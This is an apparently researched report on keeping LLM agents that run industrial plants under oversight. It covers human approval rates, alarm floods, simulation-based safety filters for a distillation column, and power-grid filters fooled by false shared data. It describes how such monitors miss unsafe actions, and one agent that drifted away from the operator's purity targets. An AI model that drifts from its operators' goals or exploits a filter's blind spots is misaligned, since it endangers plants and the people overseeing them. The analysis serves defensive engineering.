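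The usual remedy is regular practice. Under a staffing method from Britain's safety regulator, HSE (2001), operators regularly practise major-hazard scenarios on a simulator or at a desk, and anyone who covers for a control-room operator must spend a minimum time in the control room each month. At a plant with an LLM agent, operators should do some of this practice with the agent switched off. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

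### When one proposal in a hundred is unsafe

A filter can cut the number of requests, but if unsafe proposals are rare, most of the proposals it flags will still be safe. In the earlier invented example, 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe and the filter catches 95% of them. If it also flags 5% of the safe proposals, it will flag about 59 in total, of which about 50 are safe.

Unsafe and flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

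Safe but flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

Share of flagged proposals that are unsafe: 9.5 ÷ 59 = 16%

The filter sends the reviewer 59 of every 1,000 proposals, and about five out of six of those are false alarms. On average, it also misses one unsafe proposal for every 2,000 it screens, and that proposal runs without review.

The next table compares four ways to combine this filter with the reviewer from the same example, who misses 20% of unsafe proposals.

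| Arrangement | Requests to the reviewer | Unsafe actions that run | Safe proposals the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, reviewer sees everything | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reviewer decides on flagged proposals, the rest run | 59 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Filter blocks flagged proposals, the rest run | 0 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| Filter blocks flagged proposals, reviewer sees the rest | 941 | 0.1 | 49.5 |

Letting a person overrule the filter raises the number of unsafe actions from 0.5 to 2.4, but it also lets the plant use the 49.5 good proposals that the filter would have blocked. This may be worthwhile when a flag means that an action is unusual, but not when it means that the tank would burst. Software should enforce hard limits without human approval.

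If reviewers have a 20% miss rate either way, reviewing every proposal is slightly safer than reviewing only flagged ones, but it means 17 times as many requests. If the extra load raises their miss rate above 24%, reviewing every proposal is worse.

An agent that makes a proposal every five minutes makes 288 a day, or 1,000 in about three and a half days. If people reviewed only the flagged proposals, they would get about 17 requests a day instead of 288.

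Control rooms have long had a similar problem with alarms. Guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a rate greater than the operator can manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. One agent that sends an approval request every five minutes sends only two in ten minutes.

People can stop responding at much lower rates, though. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas safety group, investigators found that the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which went off 300 to 400 times a day. An agent that needs 288 approvals a day comes close to that rate, and checking a proposal properly takes longer than acknowledging an alarm.

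Plants may have to cut alarms by a factor of ten to follow EEMUA 191, the main industry guideline on them, according to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016). The hypothetical filter cuts requests by a factor of 17, but an average of 17 requests a day could include a day with none and a day with 60. A disturbance would probably trigger many requests at once, just when the operator is dealing with alarms. Designers could limit the number of requests in any ten minutes and hand control to a conventional fallback when the agent exceeds the limit.

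### Approving every action or only some

One argument for having a person approve every action is that a filter flags only what its designers or its training prepared it for, while an operator may know that a sensor has been drifting since Monday. Turan's filter could not safely decide hard cases alone. Experts doing their own work also show less automation bias than the students and paid testers in the studies with the worst figures. Fatigue is also unlikely at facilities with few requests, such as when a physicist at the Advanced Light Source approves one scan script in an afternoon.

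Supporters of selective approval can point to the 1,053 testers, who stopped few dangerous commands at the start and fewer later. They can also point out that requiring approval for everything can lead users to switch it off, as some did because it interrupted them too often.

The safety of selective approval depends heavily on the filter. A dangerous software command is often recognizable from its text, but a reactor temperature of 124 °C may be safe in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon. Anthropic's 89% is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter would work in a plant. Approving every action makes sense where actions are few and hard to reverse. For an agent that adjusts setpoints every five minutes, selective approval is probably safer if software enforces limits on each change and someone has measured which dangerous actions the filter misses.

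Another option is to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, so they evidently pay more attention to plans. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. A plan can also leave out values the agent has yet to calculate, as happens at the Advanced Light Source. The approval could therefore include a permitted range for each value, and the software could request approval again if a value falls outside its range.

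### Helping and testing the reviewer

An approval screen should show readings that don't come from the agent. If the agent wants to raise the reactor temperature because the product is too cold, the operator should see the product temperature directly from the sensor, and preferably from a second sensor as well. In the Berlin experiments, students had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. A permanent display would be easier to check, but it would not have helped everyone, since many students opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

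Reichenbach and colleagues found out who had taken in the readings by asking the students afterwards what they had seen. An approval screen could display a similar question before it accepts the reviewer's decision, at least for the most consequential actions. This takes time, so it would be practical only if requests are few.

The reviewer's incentives also matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. For example, a shift manager whose bonus depends on production would be a poor choice to approve a faster production rate.

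The same paper suggests planting known errors among an agent's proposals to check whether the reviewer catches them. In a plant, the software must prevent planted commands from ever reaching the equipment, even if the operator approves them. The test measures the catch rate of the plant's own operators, so the plant doesn't have to rely on rates measured in students or programmers. If an operator catches 24 of 30 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. At one planted error a week, 30 results would take about seven months to collect.

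## Chemical process control: retry loops and simulated checks

Chemical engineers often have a detailed simulation of their process, so software can test an agent's proposal in it before sending the proposal to the equipment. If the simulation predicts a problem, the agent receives the error and tries again. Operators therefore don't have to review every setpoint change, but the protection depends on the simulation and on the limits the designers chose.

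### Propose, simulate, try again

Vyas and Mercangöz divide the retry loop among several components. One agent proposes an action, a digital twin simulates it, and a validator checks the predicted result against fixed rules. If a rule fails, a reprompting agent rewrites the request to explain the error, and the first agent tries again. If the retries run out, a conservative fallback controller or a person takes over.

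The loop was tested on two small laboratory heaters. The agent had to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Each proposal set the power of both heaters for the next 30 seconds. The validator checked whether the average would move closer to the target, then whether both powers were between 0 and 0.3 watts. After a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best action available instead of the conservative fallback.

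For comparison, a PID controller, the standard industrial type, did the same job. It calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

| Heaters | Controller | Average error in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Real | PID | 0.76 |
| Real | GPT-3.5 | 1.03 |
| Simulated | PID | 0.21 |
| Simulated | GPT-3.5 | 0.62 |
| Simulated | GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| Simulated | GPT-4o-mini | 1.29 |
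| Simulated | Llama 3.2 | 1.88 |

According to the abstract, the LLM performed similarly to PID control. That is fair for the real heaters, where GPT-3.5's error was about a third larger than PID's, but in simulation its error was three times as large.

Slow decisions were part of the problem. With the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73, although each one covered only the next 30 seconds. The temperatures kept changing in the meantime, so the model was working from old readings, which led to more retries. In simulation, the software paused the heaters while the model worked.

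The models also made physics mistakes. One gave both heaters equal power and overheated the one that was already hotter. Another ignored heat losses. A third calculated the whole temperature change in one large step, and errors of this kind added up to 3.3 degrees over a 30-second prediction. These models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

### What retries can fix

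According to the abstract, removing the retry loop showed that it is critical, but the paper gives no results for that comparison. The closest measurements come from an earlier experiment, which Vyas and Mercangöz describe in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*. For 40 minutes in that experiment, an agent had to switch a heater on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C.

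| Model | Correct at first | Correct after retries | Minutes outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 85% | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 90% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 96% | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 19.6 |

Retries helped the weaker models most. GPT-3.5 got 169 decisions wrong at first and corrected 107 of them. Better decisions did not always improve control, however. GPT-4 was right far more often than GPT-3.5, yet the temperature was outside the range for longer under its control. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute this to GPT-4's slowness, since it answered only about every 19 seconds.

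A two-line program would have made all of these decisions correctly. The validator had to contain the rule to check the agent, so it could have switched the heater itself. A retry loop is more useful when a good action is hard to find but easy to check, as when a fault leaves a plant with an unusual combination of working parts.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM agents handle faults in two simulated plants. In one, the cooling valve of a reactor stuck nearly closed, and the agent had to find new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and feed. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all ten runs, typically after about two retries. GPT-4o-mini succeeded without a retry in four runs and failed in the other six after using all five retries.

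The difference suggests that retries correct slips but don't help when a model misinterprets how the fault limits the plant. The model can then keep proposing plausible actions that fail for the same reason. The 2025 paper found similar behaviour in a route-finding puzzle, where models often repeated routes despite instructions in the new prompt to avoid them.

Vyas and colleagues count a run as a failure if the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating. This is the right way to measure the agent, but it is a weak measure of safety, since a plant with a good fallback can be safe even with a poor agent.

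The type of check affects how many retries are practical. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks against written rules from checks by simulation. A rule check can almost instantly catch a reference to a nonexistent valve or a forbidden switch straight from filling to emptying. Detecting that a temperature setpoint is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum requires simulation, which takes longer, so the agent gets fewer attempts. The tutorial recommends telling the agent which limit it broke, by how much and with which actuator, and limiting repeats of the same type of error instead of the total number of retries.

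A simulation can also only test an action against faults that someone has modelled. If the plant develops a kind of leak that the digital twin doesn't model, the twin will simulate a plant without the leak and may approve an action that makes the leak worse.

### A distillation column under four kinds of control

Rosenthal's study of July 2026 uses a simulated distillation column instead of real equipment, but it has many more runs and compares an agent with stronger conventional control. The column separates two liquids by their boiling points. Heat at the bottom drives vapour up the column, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid and sends part of it back down. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the bottom.

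The column is Skogestad's Column A, a standard test case with 40 stages. Its top product should contain 99% of the light component and its bottom product only 1%. The controllers adjust the flow of liquid returned from the top and the flow of vapour boiled up from the bottom. Each flow strongly affects both products, so correcting one product's purity disturbs the other's.

Rosenthal compared four configurations:

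| Configuration | Source of the purity targets | Controller that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional control | Operator, fixed | PID |
| Model-predictive control | Operator, fixed | MPC |
| Agent | LLM, every five minutes | MPC |
| Agent with filter | LLM, if the filter agrees | MPC |

Model-predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the process to calculate the best next moves, and recalculates them as new readings arrive. The version here uses a linear model, which is accurate near one operating point and less accurate further away. Rosenthal found no single tuning that worked well both near normal operation and far from it, so an agent might help by choosing better targets.

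The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. In each cycle it received the purities, flows, feed conditions and accumulated error, and returned two targets with a reason. Simple rules checked the format and whether the top target was higher than the bottom one. The agent had two chances to revise a faulty answer.

### Better at new targets, worse at disturbances

The study measures error as the deviation from the target multiplied by time. If one purity is 1 percentage point off target for 60 minutes, the error is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. The main comparison uses the 95th percentile, which 95% of the errors stay below, because a plant operator cares about the bad runs.

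Rosenthal tested 16 operating points with different feed flows and compositions. In half of the runs, the column started away from its targets, with settings meant for normal operation, and the agent's error was 2.8 times smaller than that of model predictive control (MPC) alone. In the other half, the column started on target and the feed then changed. The agent's error in these runs was about ten times larger than that of MPC alone, and the confidence interval extends to 16 times.

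An agent that changes the MPC's targets can help when the controller's model fits the column badly. When the model fits well, it is usually best to leave the targets unchanged after a disturbance and let the controller respond, so an agent has little to add and can do damage.

The first result is less certain than the second. Roughly 416 of the agent's 800 runs towards new targets collapsed. If the comparison leaves those out, it may make the agent look better than it was. A second model, Nemotron-3-Super, collapsed in 767 of 800 such runs, and Rosenthal does not treat the other 33 as confirmation. Nemotron-3-Super completed most of the disturbance runs, with an error 1.7 to 2 times that of MPC. Rosenthal also didn't test more advanced versions of MPC, which might have reached new targets as well as the agent did.

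In this test, putting the agent directly above the PID controllers, which could save a plant the cost of MPC, increased the error for all four disturbances. After a 20% rise in feed flow, for example, the error was 1.02 with the agent and 0.33 with PID control alone.

### How the filter decides

The fourth configuration adds a safety filter, which tests each proposal as follows:

1. It copies the complete state of the simulated column.
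2. It runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. The controllers work as usual and the feed stays as it is now.
3. It compares the result with nine limits and calculates a margin for each one. A negative margin means that the column would cross the limit.
4. It admits the proposal if every margin is acceptable. Otherwise it uses the last target it accepted.
5. It logs the margins and the decision, and for a blocked proposal also the limit that failed and the substitute.

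The nine limits cover the purity of both products, the amount of liquid in the condenser and reboiler, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators. If the simulation fails, the filter blocks the proposal. The filter contains no LLM, so anyone with the simulation model and the list of limits can reproduce its decisions.

### An agent that followed the plant

The filter was most useful when the agent abandoned its targets. When the feed flow rose by 20% at one operating point, too much of the light component began to enter the bottom product. The agent should have held the target at 1%, but in 6 of 10 runs without the filter it treated the drifting value as the new target and kept raising the target as the product got worse. In one logged case, the light component was heading toward 69%.

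The filter did not block the early drift because each new target was only slightly worse than the last and all nine margins were still positive. It began blocking targets when the simulation showed the light component exceeding the 3% limit. By then the last accepted target had also drifted, so the filter held the column near that limit instead of at the 1% the operator wanted.

Even so, the median error fell from 6.4 to 0.49, and the 95th-percentile error, which with only ten runs is in effect the error of the worst run, fell from 11.5 to 0.77. An error of 11.5 is equivalent to one purity being 19 percentage points off for the whole hour, and 0.77 to about 1.3 points.

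In 7 of 48 blocks in a first round of tests, the filter rejected the agent's attempt to return to the original target. In one logged case, it did so because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. The filter blocked no such attempts in the second round, so this may be rare, but a filter that keeps a bad target in place and rejects a return to the original could prolong a plant's problems.

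Clarifying the agent's instructions worked better than the filter. The original prompt told the agent to minimize the error but did not make clear that this meant the distance from the operator's targets. After Rosenthal added one instruction to clarify this, none of the next ten runs showed the failure, and the median error was 0.13, compared with 0.49 with the filter. But someone had to discover the failure before correcting the prompt, whereas the filter limited the damage without anyone needing to know the cause. Rosenthal tested the new prompt only on DeepSeek.

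### Why 534 blocks came from one limit

In its largest test, the filter checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, or 32%. Of these blocks, 534 came from a limit that capped the top product's purity at 99%, which was also the target. Only 47, at two operating points, came from the drifting targets, which Rosenthal had expected to cause most of the blocks.

After a change in the feed, the top purity under the MPC often settled 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above its target. This put the column over the limit even when the agent had proposed exactly what the operator wanted.

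The log of one such case, at an operating point with 20% less feed than normal, shows how small the differences were:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Proposed targets | 99% at the top, 1% at the bottom |
| Limit that failed | Top purity at most 99% |
| Simulated top purity | 99.0483% |
| Margin | 0.990000 − 0.990483 = −0.000483 |
| Allowed rounding error | 0.000001 |
| Time of the first violation | 6 seconds into the simulation |
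| Decision | Block |
| Substitute | None |

This was the first proposal of the run, so the filter had no earlier accepted proposal to substitute. The run therefore ended, as designed. The feed was not due to change for another five minutes, so the disturbance played no part. All 50 runs at this operating point ended the same way, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

It would be a mistake to call all 534 blocks false alarms. Rosenthal also sorts the same 590 blocks by their effect. In 318 cases, the filter replaced a proposal that departed from the operator's targets, and Rosenthal describes these proposals as actively harmful. In 221 cases, the agent proposed the operator's targets, the filter blocked them, and the substitute was the same targets, so they took effect anyway. The remaining 51 blocks ended a run. The totals leave little room for doubt about how the two ways of counting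 overlap:

| Effect of the block | Top-purity limit | Other limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal | 263–271 | 47–55 | 318 |
| Replaced the operator's targets with themselves | 213–221 | 0–8 | 221 |
| Ended the run | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Total | 534 | 56 | 590 |

The same limit that blocked good proposals therefore blocked at least 263 of the 318 harmful ones. The filter improved the outcome there, but it did not really distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

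In normal operation, for three of the four feed disturbances, the filter accepted the first proposal (the operator's targets) and blocked all 11 later ones in every run, so the agent no longer had any influence on the column. When the feed flow fell by 20%, the median error was 0.061 with the filter and 0.198 without it, so the column did better without the agent's later proposals. In several tests outside normal operation, the errors were similar with and without the filter, so "harmful" may be too strong a word for some of the 318.

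In a real plant, operators who see a filter repeatedly block sensible proposals may start to ignore its alerts or ask for a way to bypass it. Rosenthal first suggests keeping the target some distance inside the limit. With a target of 98.9% and the same overshoot of up to 0.063 points, the purity would reach at most 98.963%, so the filter would not block the proposals. The product would be slightly less pure. The plant could also raise the limit, since a product that is a little too pure usually wastes energy but doesn't endanger anyone. Rosenthal did not test either change.

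A filter could instead compare each proposal with making no change, as Alhazmi's filter for a simulated chemical plant does. A proposal to keep the current targets can't be worse than making no change, so this filter would not have blocked the 221 such proposals that took effect anyway. But an agent could approach a limit in steps that are each too small to count as worse, so a plant would also need a fixed limit.

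### What a passed check guarantees

The filter admits a proposal only if the simulated column stays within nine limits for 30 minutes, regardless of the agent's reasons for proposing it. The real column will stay within those limits only if several assumptions hold.

The check assumes that the feed stays the same. If the feed changes a minute after the check, the column runs for up to four more minutes on targets that the filter tested for a different feed. The next check will use the new feed, but the targets that were safe before may no longer be available.

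The simulation also holds the proposed targets constant for the full 30 minutes, but the agent can change them after five, so the filter never tests the sequence of targets the column will get. This is why the filter missed the start of the drift, and it also explains the three trips in Alhazmi's tests. A longer simulation would catch slower effects of a single move, but it wouldn't predict what the agent will propose next.

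Dangers outside the nine limits, such as corrosion or the price of the energy used, are not covered.

The most important assumption is that the simulation matches the column. In Rosenthal's study it matched perfectly because the filter copied the simulated column exactly and ran the copy with the same equations, so the study didn't test the effect of model error. The copy also included all 82 values that describe the column's state (the composition and amount of liquid at each of 41 points). A real column has far fewer sensors, so software would have to estimate most of these values, and a faulty measurement could make the simulation start from the wrong state.

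The margins in the study were too small for a real plant. Suppose a good model predicts purity to within 0.1 percentage points. That error is larger than every overshoot that triggered the 534 blocks, so the filter would block some harmless proposals and allow some that cross the limit. The designers would have to add the model error to the safety margin. Allowing 0.063 points for overshoot and 0.1 for model error would put the purity target at about 98.8%.

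The filter blocked 100% of the proposals that its own simulation found unsafe, which Rosenthal points out was almost inevitable. Recalculating the decisions from the logged margins gave no mismatches in 1,839 proposals, which shows that the log is consistent. An independent test of the filter would need a different model of the column or a real column.

### Simplex and shielding

Control engineers have put simple, trusted mechanisms around complex controllers since the 1990s. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine while it is safe to do so, and a simpler backup takes over when it isn't. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that checks for an approaching violation and decision logic that chooses which controller's output to use. In an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in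 which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

To determine when to switch to the backup, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) separates admissible states, which are within all limits, from recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine within them indefinitely. If a reactor trips at 175 °C, then at 170 °C it is within its limit, but the state is not recoverable if the temperature would still reach 176 °C under full cooling. The switch has to come earlier, with a margin for how far the temperature can rise before the next decision. If it can rise by 2 °C a minute and the software decides every five minutes, the margin has to be 10 °C.

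Rosenthal's filter uses the basic idea of Simplex but has no set of recoverable states. It checks that the column will be within its limits for 30 minutes, not that it can return to a safe state afterwards. Its fallback, the last accepted target, is also weaker than Simplex's, because that target passed its check when the column was in a different state and the filter doesn't test it again. In most of the 221 cases above, the limit was trivial and the substitute did no harm. With a more serious limit, the same rule could apply a target that had just failed the check.

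Engineers can't always prove in advance that a backup controller is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace this proof. They use the method to prevent collisions among simulated F-16 aircraft whose neural network controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. For the distillation column, a similar approach would mean simulating both the proposal and the substitute, and having another option ready if both fail.

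Shielding comes from research on programs that learn by trial and error. Engineers write a safety rule in formal logic, such as "the tank never overflows", and software uses it to build a shield that keeps the learning program from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that requires only the program's inputs and outputs, the rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. It would therefore work just as well around an LLM.

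A rule of this kind applies to the whole future, not just the next 30 minutes. If the simplified model is right, a shield can refuse the first step towards a situation with no safe way out. According to the 2017 paper, the method's main downside is that somebody has to build that model. This is manageable for a tank with a few water levels, but a distillation column with 82 continuously changing values is much harder to simplify without losing the effects that matter, so simulating one proposal at a time is an attractive compromise.

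### A learned forecast for a water tank

Some plants have years of sensor data but no good simulation. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) replace the simulation with TimesFM, a forecasting model that Google trained on many kinds of time series. They used recordings from an experimental water-treatment plant and added artificial attacks that raised the water-level readings of a tank whose critical level is 1,000 mm.

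When TimesFM forecasts a level above this limit, an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Software first checks that the values are within the permitted range. It then calculates the level for each proposal as

new forecast = old forecast − drain rate × time spent draining,

and chooses the proposal with the lowest peak, as long as it is lower than with no action. If the old forecast is 1,050 mm after ten steps and the drain removes 20 mm per step, the new one is 850 mm. After the first step, however, the drain has removed only 20 mm, so it can do little about a peak that comes at once.

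TimesFM forecasts only what happens if nobody acts. The formula then adds the effect of the drain, assuming that the valve works and that the water level falls at a constant rate. A blocked drain would therefore not show up in the forecast. The distillation filter simulates how the whole column responds to the new targets.

Gopali and colleagues ran 15 trials with TimesFM and with two other kinds of neural network, LSTM and TCN. They report that the system prevented five breaches with TimesFM, four with LSTM and two with TCN, and conclude that TimesFM is best. The number of breaches that each model forecast puts this in a different light:

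| Forecasting model | Trials with a forecast breach | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

A breach counted as prevented if it disappeared from the model's own forecast after the software subtracted the drained water. By this measure, the LSTM version prevented every breach it forecast. TimesFM prevented more in total, partly because it forecast more. These trials can't show which forecasts were right, because they used recorded water data, which draining couldn't change.

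Gopali and colleagues also report that the system carried out no physically invalid action. They credit the forecasting model with catching proposals to add water to a tank that was already too full. The system also checks that the drain rate has the right sign, and this check would catch those proposals too. The software rejected 16 of 24 proposals, but it could choose only one of the three proposals in each trial, so the count is little evidence of safety.

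In three of the eight trials with a TimesFM breach, even the best proposal left the forecast above 1,000 mm. In the first trial, the best proposal lowered the forecast peak from 1,183 mm to 1,141 mm. The software accepted these proposals because they were better than doing nothing. Draining some water was sensible, but the system should also have called an operator or started a stronger fallback, such as stopping the feed pumps, which the plant's manual lists as a way to halt the rise.

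## Power grids: when the agent and its safety filter rely on the same data

Rosenthal's filter simulated the distillation column with the column's own equations, so it always had a correct model of the equipment. Power grid software has to work from incomplete measurements and records that may be wrong, and an agent and its safety filter usually share both. If the shared data are wrong, the same error may lead the agent to propose a harmful action and the filter to approve it.

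Utilities use AI for tasks such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). Researchers are testing, mostly in simulation, agents that would do more. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives the usual design rule that a verification step must check an agent's output against physical and operating limits before anyone relies on it.

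### A filter with the wrong line ratings

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a filter that follows this rule. An agent may propose opening a line, changing a generator's output or cutting some customers' supply. The filter calculates the resulting power flows and releases the action only if the network stays connected and every line and generator stays within its limits. It also limits how much supply the agent may cut.

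Rafy tested TwinGridShield on a simulated network with 14 buses (connection points) and 20 lines, using a random generator in place of the LLM. In 500 trials that represented an attack, the generator made 421 unsafe proposals. A format check released all 421, a filter that looked for suspicious wording released 210, and TwinGridShield released none.

The filter's network model had also determined which proposals counted as unsafe, so the zero shows only that the code applies its rule correctly. Rafy therefore treats a second experiment as the main result. In that experiment, the filter kept the same model, but the simulated network differed from it.

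| Size of the error | Unsafe actions approved, customer loads wrong | Unsafe actions approved, line ratings too optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% (loads) or 5% (ratings) | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| Up to 10% or 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 20% or 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Suppose a line's recorded limit is 100 megawatts, but its real limit is 80. The filter will approve an action that puts 90 megawatts on it. Errors in the loads did less harm than errors in the line ratings, because some loads were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out, while the line ratings were all wrong in the same direction.

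An operator could use only 80% of each recorded rating. That would stop the overload, but it would also block safe actions wherever the records were right.

### Deciding how much solar power to accept

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026; not the Xia whose digital twin appeared earlier) examines the problem of shared data for a different decision by the agent: whether a group of solar systems may send more power into the local grid.

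A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation to homes and businesses. The voltage normally falls along the feeder, but solar systems that feed in power can raise it. US utilities normally have to keep a 120-volt supply between 114 and 126 volts (Narang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2021, *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*). Engineers often write these limits as 0.95 and 1.05 times the nominal voltage.

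Operators can stay below the upper limit by capping the power that solar systems export. Some Australian companies now vary these caps with network conditions. CSIRO, the national science agency, calls the varying caps dynamic operating envelopes. Powercor offers to let some customers export up to 10 kilowatts most of the time, with temporary cuts when the network is under strain (*Flexible exports is coming*, 2026). According to Endeavour Energy's *Flexible exports*, such connections became the default for eligible new systems in November 2026.

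In Xia's simulations, two to five solar systems are running at no more than a fifth of their available power, and the operator receives a request to let them export more. The request is safe if the voltage stays within limits everywhere on the feeder. Suppose the most exposed house is at 1.041 times the nominal voltage and the extra power would raise that by 0.015. The result would be 1.056, or 126.7 volts, which is above the limit, so the operator should refuse the request or allow only part of it.

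### Estimating voltages that nobody measures

The operator doesn't have a live reading from every house. Software has to estimate most voltages from four kinds of data:

| Source | What it provides | Typical error in Xia's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The utility's own sensors | Voltage at the substation and regulators, power flow at four switches | 0.3% for voltage, slightly over 1% for power |
| Solar systems, through online services | Each system's output and voltage | 1% of capacity for output, 0.3% for voltage |
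| Forecasts | Each customer's consumption | 30% |
| Records | Wiring and equipment settings | Unknown |

The program looks for the set of voltages that fits all the measurements best and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It does this by minimizing the sum, over all measurements, of

((measured value − value implied by the estimate) ÷ typical error)².

For example, suppose one sensor reads 1.040 with a typical error of 0.003, and a calculation from forecasts gives 1.010 with a typical error of 0.009. The sensor's error is a third as large, so its reading gets nine times the weight, and the estimate is (9 × 1.040 + 1.010) ÷ 10 = 1.037.

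Standard tests then check for measurements that conflict with the rest. They can find a conflict only where measurements overlap, and few measurements on a feeder do.

The ordinary filter approves a request if the data pass these tests and, at every point on the feeder,

estimated voltage + predicted rise ≤ 1.05.

A simulation supplies the predicted rise. With accurate data and records, this filter approved only 3% of unsafe requests and rejected only 3% of safe ones, even though all the requests were close to the limit.

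Now suppose that false data lower the estimate for the exposed house from 1.041 to 1.031. The agent adds the predicted rise of 0.015, gets 1.046 and proposes the change. The filter gets the same result and approves the change, which raises the real voltage to 1.056. The filter could have caught a mistake in the agent's addition, but it missed this error because it used the same false estimate.

The data that solar systems report are a plausible weak point. Xia cites a 2025 security study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and online services of three major manufacturers.

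### Checking the voltage with a separate meter

Xia's independent check uses the utility's smart meters, whose readings arrive by a different route. After the ordinary filter has approved a request, the software reads four meters and requires that, at each one,

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.05.

If the meter at the exposed house reads 1.040, the sum is 1.055 and the filter rejects the request. It then passes the request and the failed check to an operator.

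The software reads the meters where the requested change would raise the voltage most. If it instead read the meters at the points with the highest estimated voltage, false data could also influence which meters it reads. When Xia chose meters this way, the share of unsafe requests that got through rose from 3% to 15%. For a similar reason, the software should calculate the predicted voltage rise from the export caps that the operator set, not from what the solar systems report.

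The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Let *m* be the meter reading and *p* the predicted rise. Let *e* be the amount by which the meter reads too low, and *d* the amount by which the prediction is too small. The true voltage after the change is then

(m + e) + (p + d) = (m + p) + e + d ≤ 1.05 + e + d.

Suppose the true voltage is 1.041 but the meter reads 1.038, and the change will raise the voltage by 0.013 but the simulation predicts 0.012. The predicted voltage is exactly 1.050, the limit, so the request passes. The true voltage will be 1.054, or about 126.5 volts, which is half a volt too high. The excess of 0.004 is the sum of the meter error (0.003) and the simulation error (0.001).

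The estimated voltage does not appear in the formula, so it no longer matters how wrong it is. The guarantee still needs three assumptions:

- The meter reading is independent. It must not pass through the corrupted system, and the meter must be where the records place it.
- Both errors are small. Xia gives the meters a typical lasting error of 0.3%, but some will be worse. False data can also affect the predicted rise a little, because the simulation starts from the estimate.
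- The dangerous point has a meter that the software reads. The formula says nothing about a fifth house.

### Trying part of the change first

Wrong records can make the predicted rise too small. To test the prediction, the software can carry out a quarter or half of the request, read the meters again and compare the actual rise with the predicted one. Any lasting error in a meter cancels out because the same meter takes both readings.

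Suppose the full request should raise the voltage by 0.012, but the records are wrong and the true figure is 0.018. Half the request should add 0.006 but adds 0.009. The 0.003 difference is about twice the normal random variation between two readings, so the software has a fair chance of detecting it. With a quarter of the request, the difference is only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

The software tries half the change only if the voltage readings are far enough below the limit to allow for a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted, plus meter error. When the voltage is closest to the limit, it therefore has to use the less informative trial.

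### Results on a simulated feeder

Xia used a standard 123-bus test feeder and added 26 solar systems with a total capacity of 8.13 megawatts. One simulation represented the real grid, and a model with imperfect measurements and records represented what the operator knew. The 1,654 requests covered normal operation, false data and several kinds of wrong records. Safe requests would have brought the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

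The next table shows how each filter handled unsafe requests when stealthy false data replaced the solar systems' reports, and how it handled safe requests when all data were accurate. The false-data figures are based on 147 unsafe requests.

| Filter | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary filter with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
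| Ordinary filter with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Ask the solar systems for their voltage again | 94% | 3% |
| Compare meter readings with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Add the predicted rise to the meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, with a partial trial | 3.1% | 22% |

Querying the solar systems again barely helped, because the second response came from the same corrupted source. Comparing the meter readings with the estimate missed many unsafe requests, because a meter's normal error can hide a small discrepancy. The same readings were far more useful when the software recalculated the final voltage from them.

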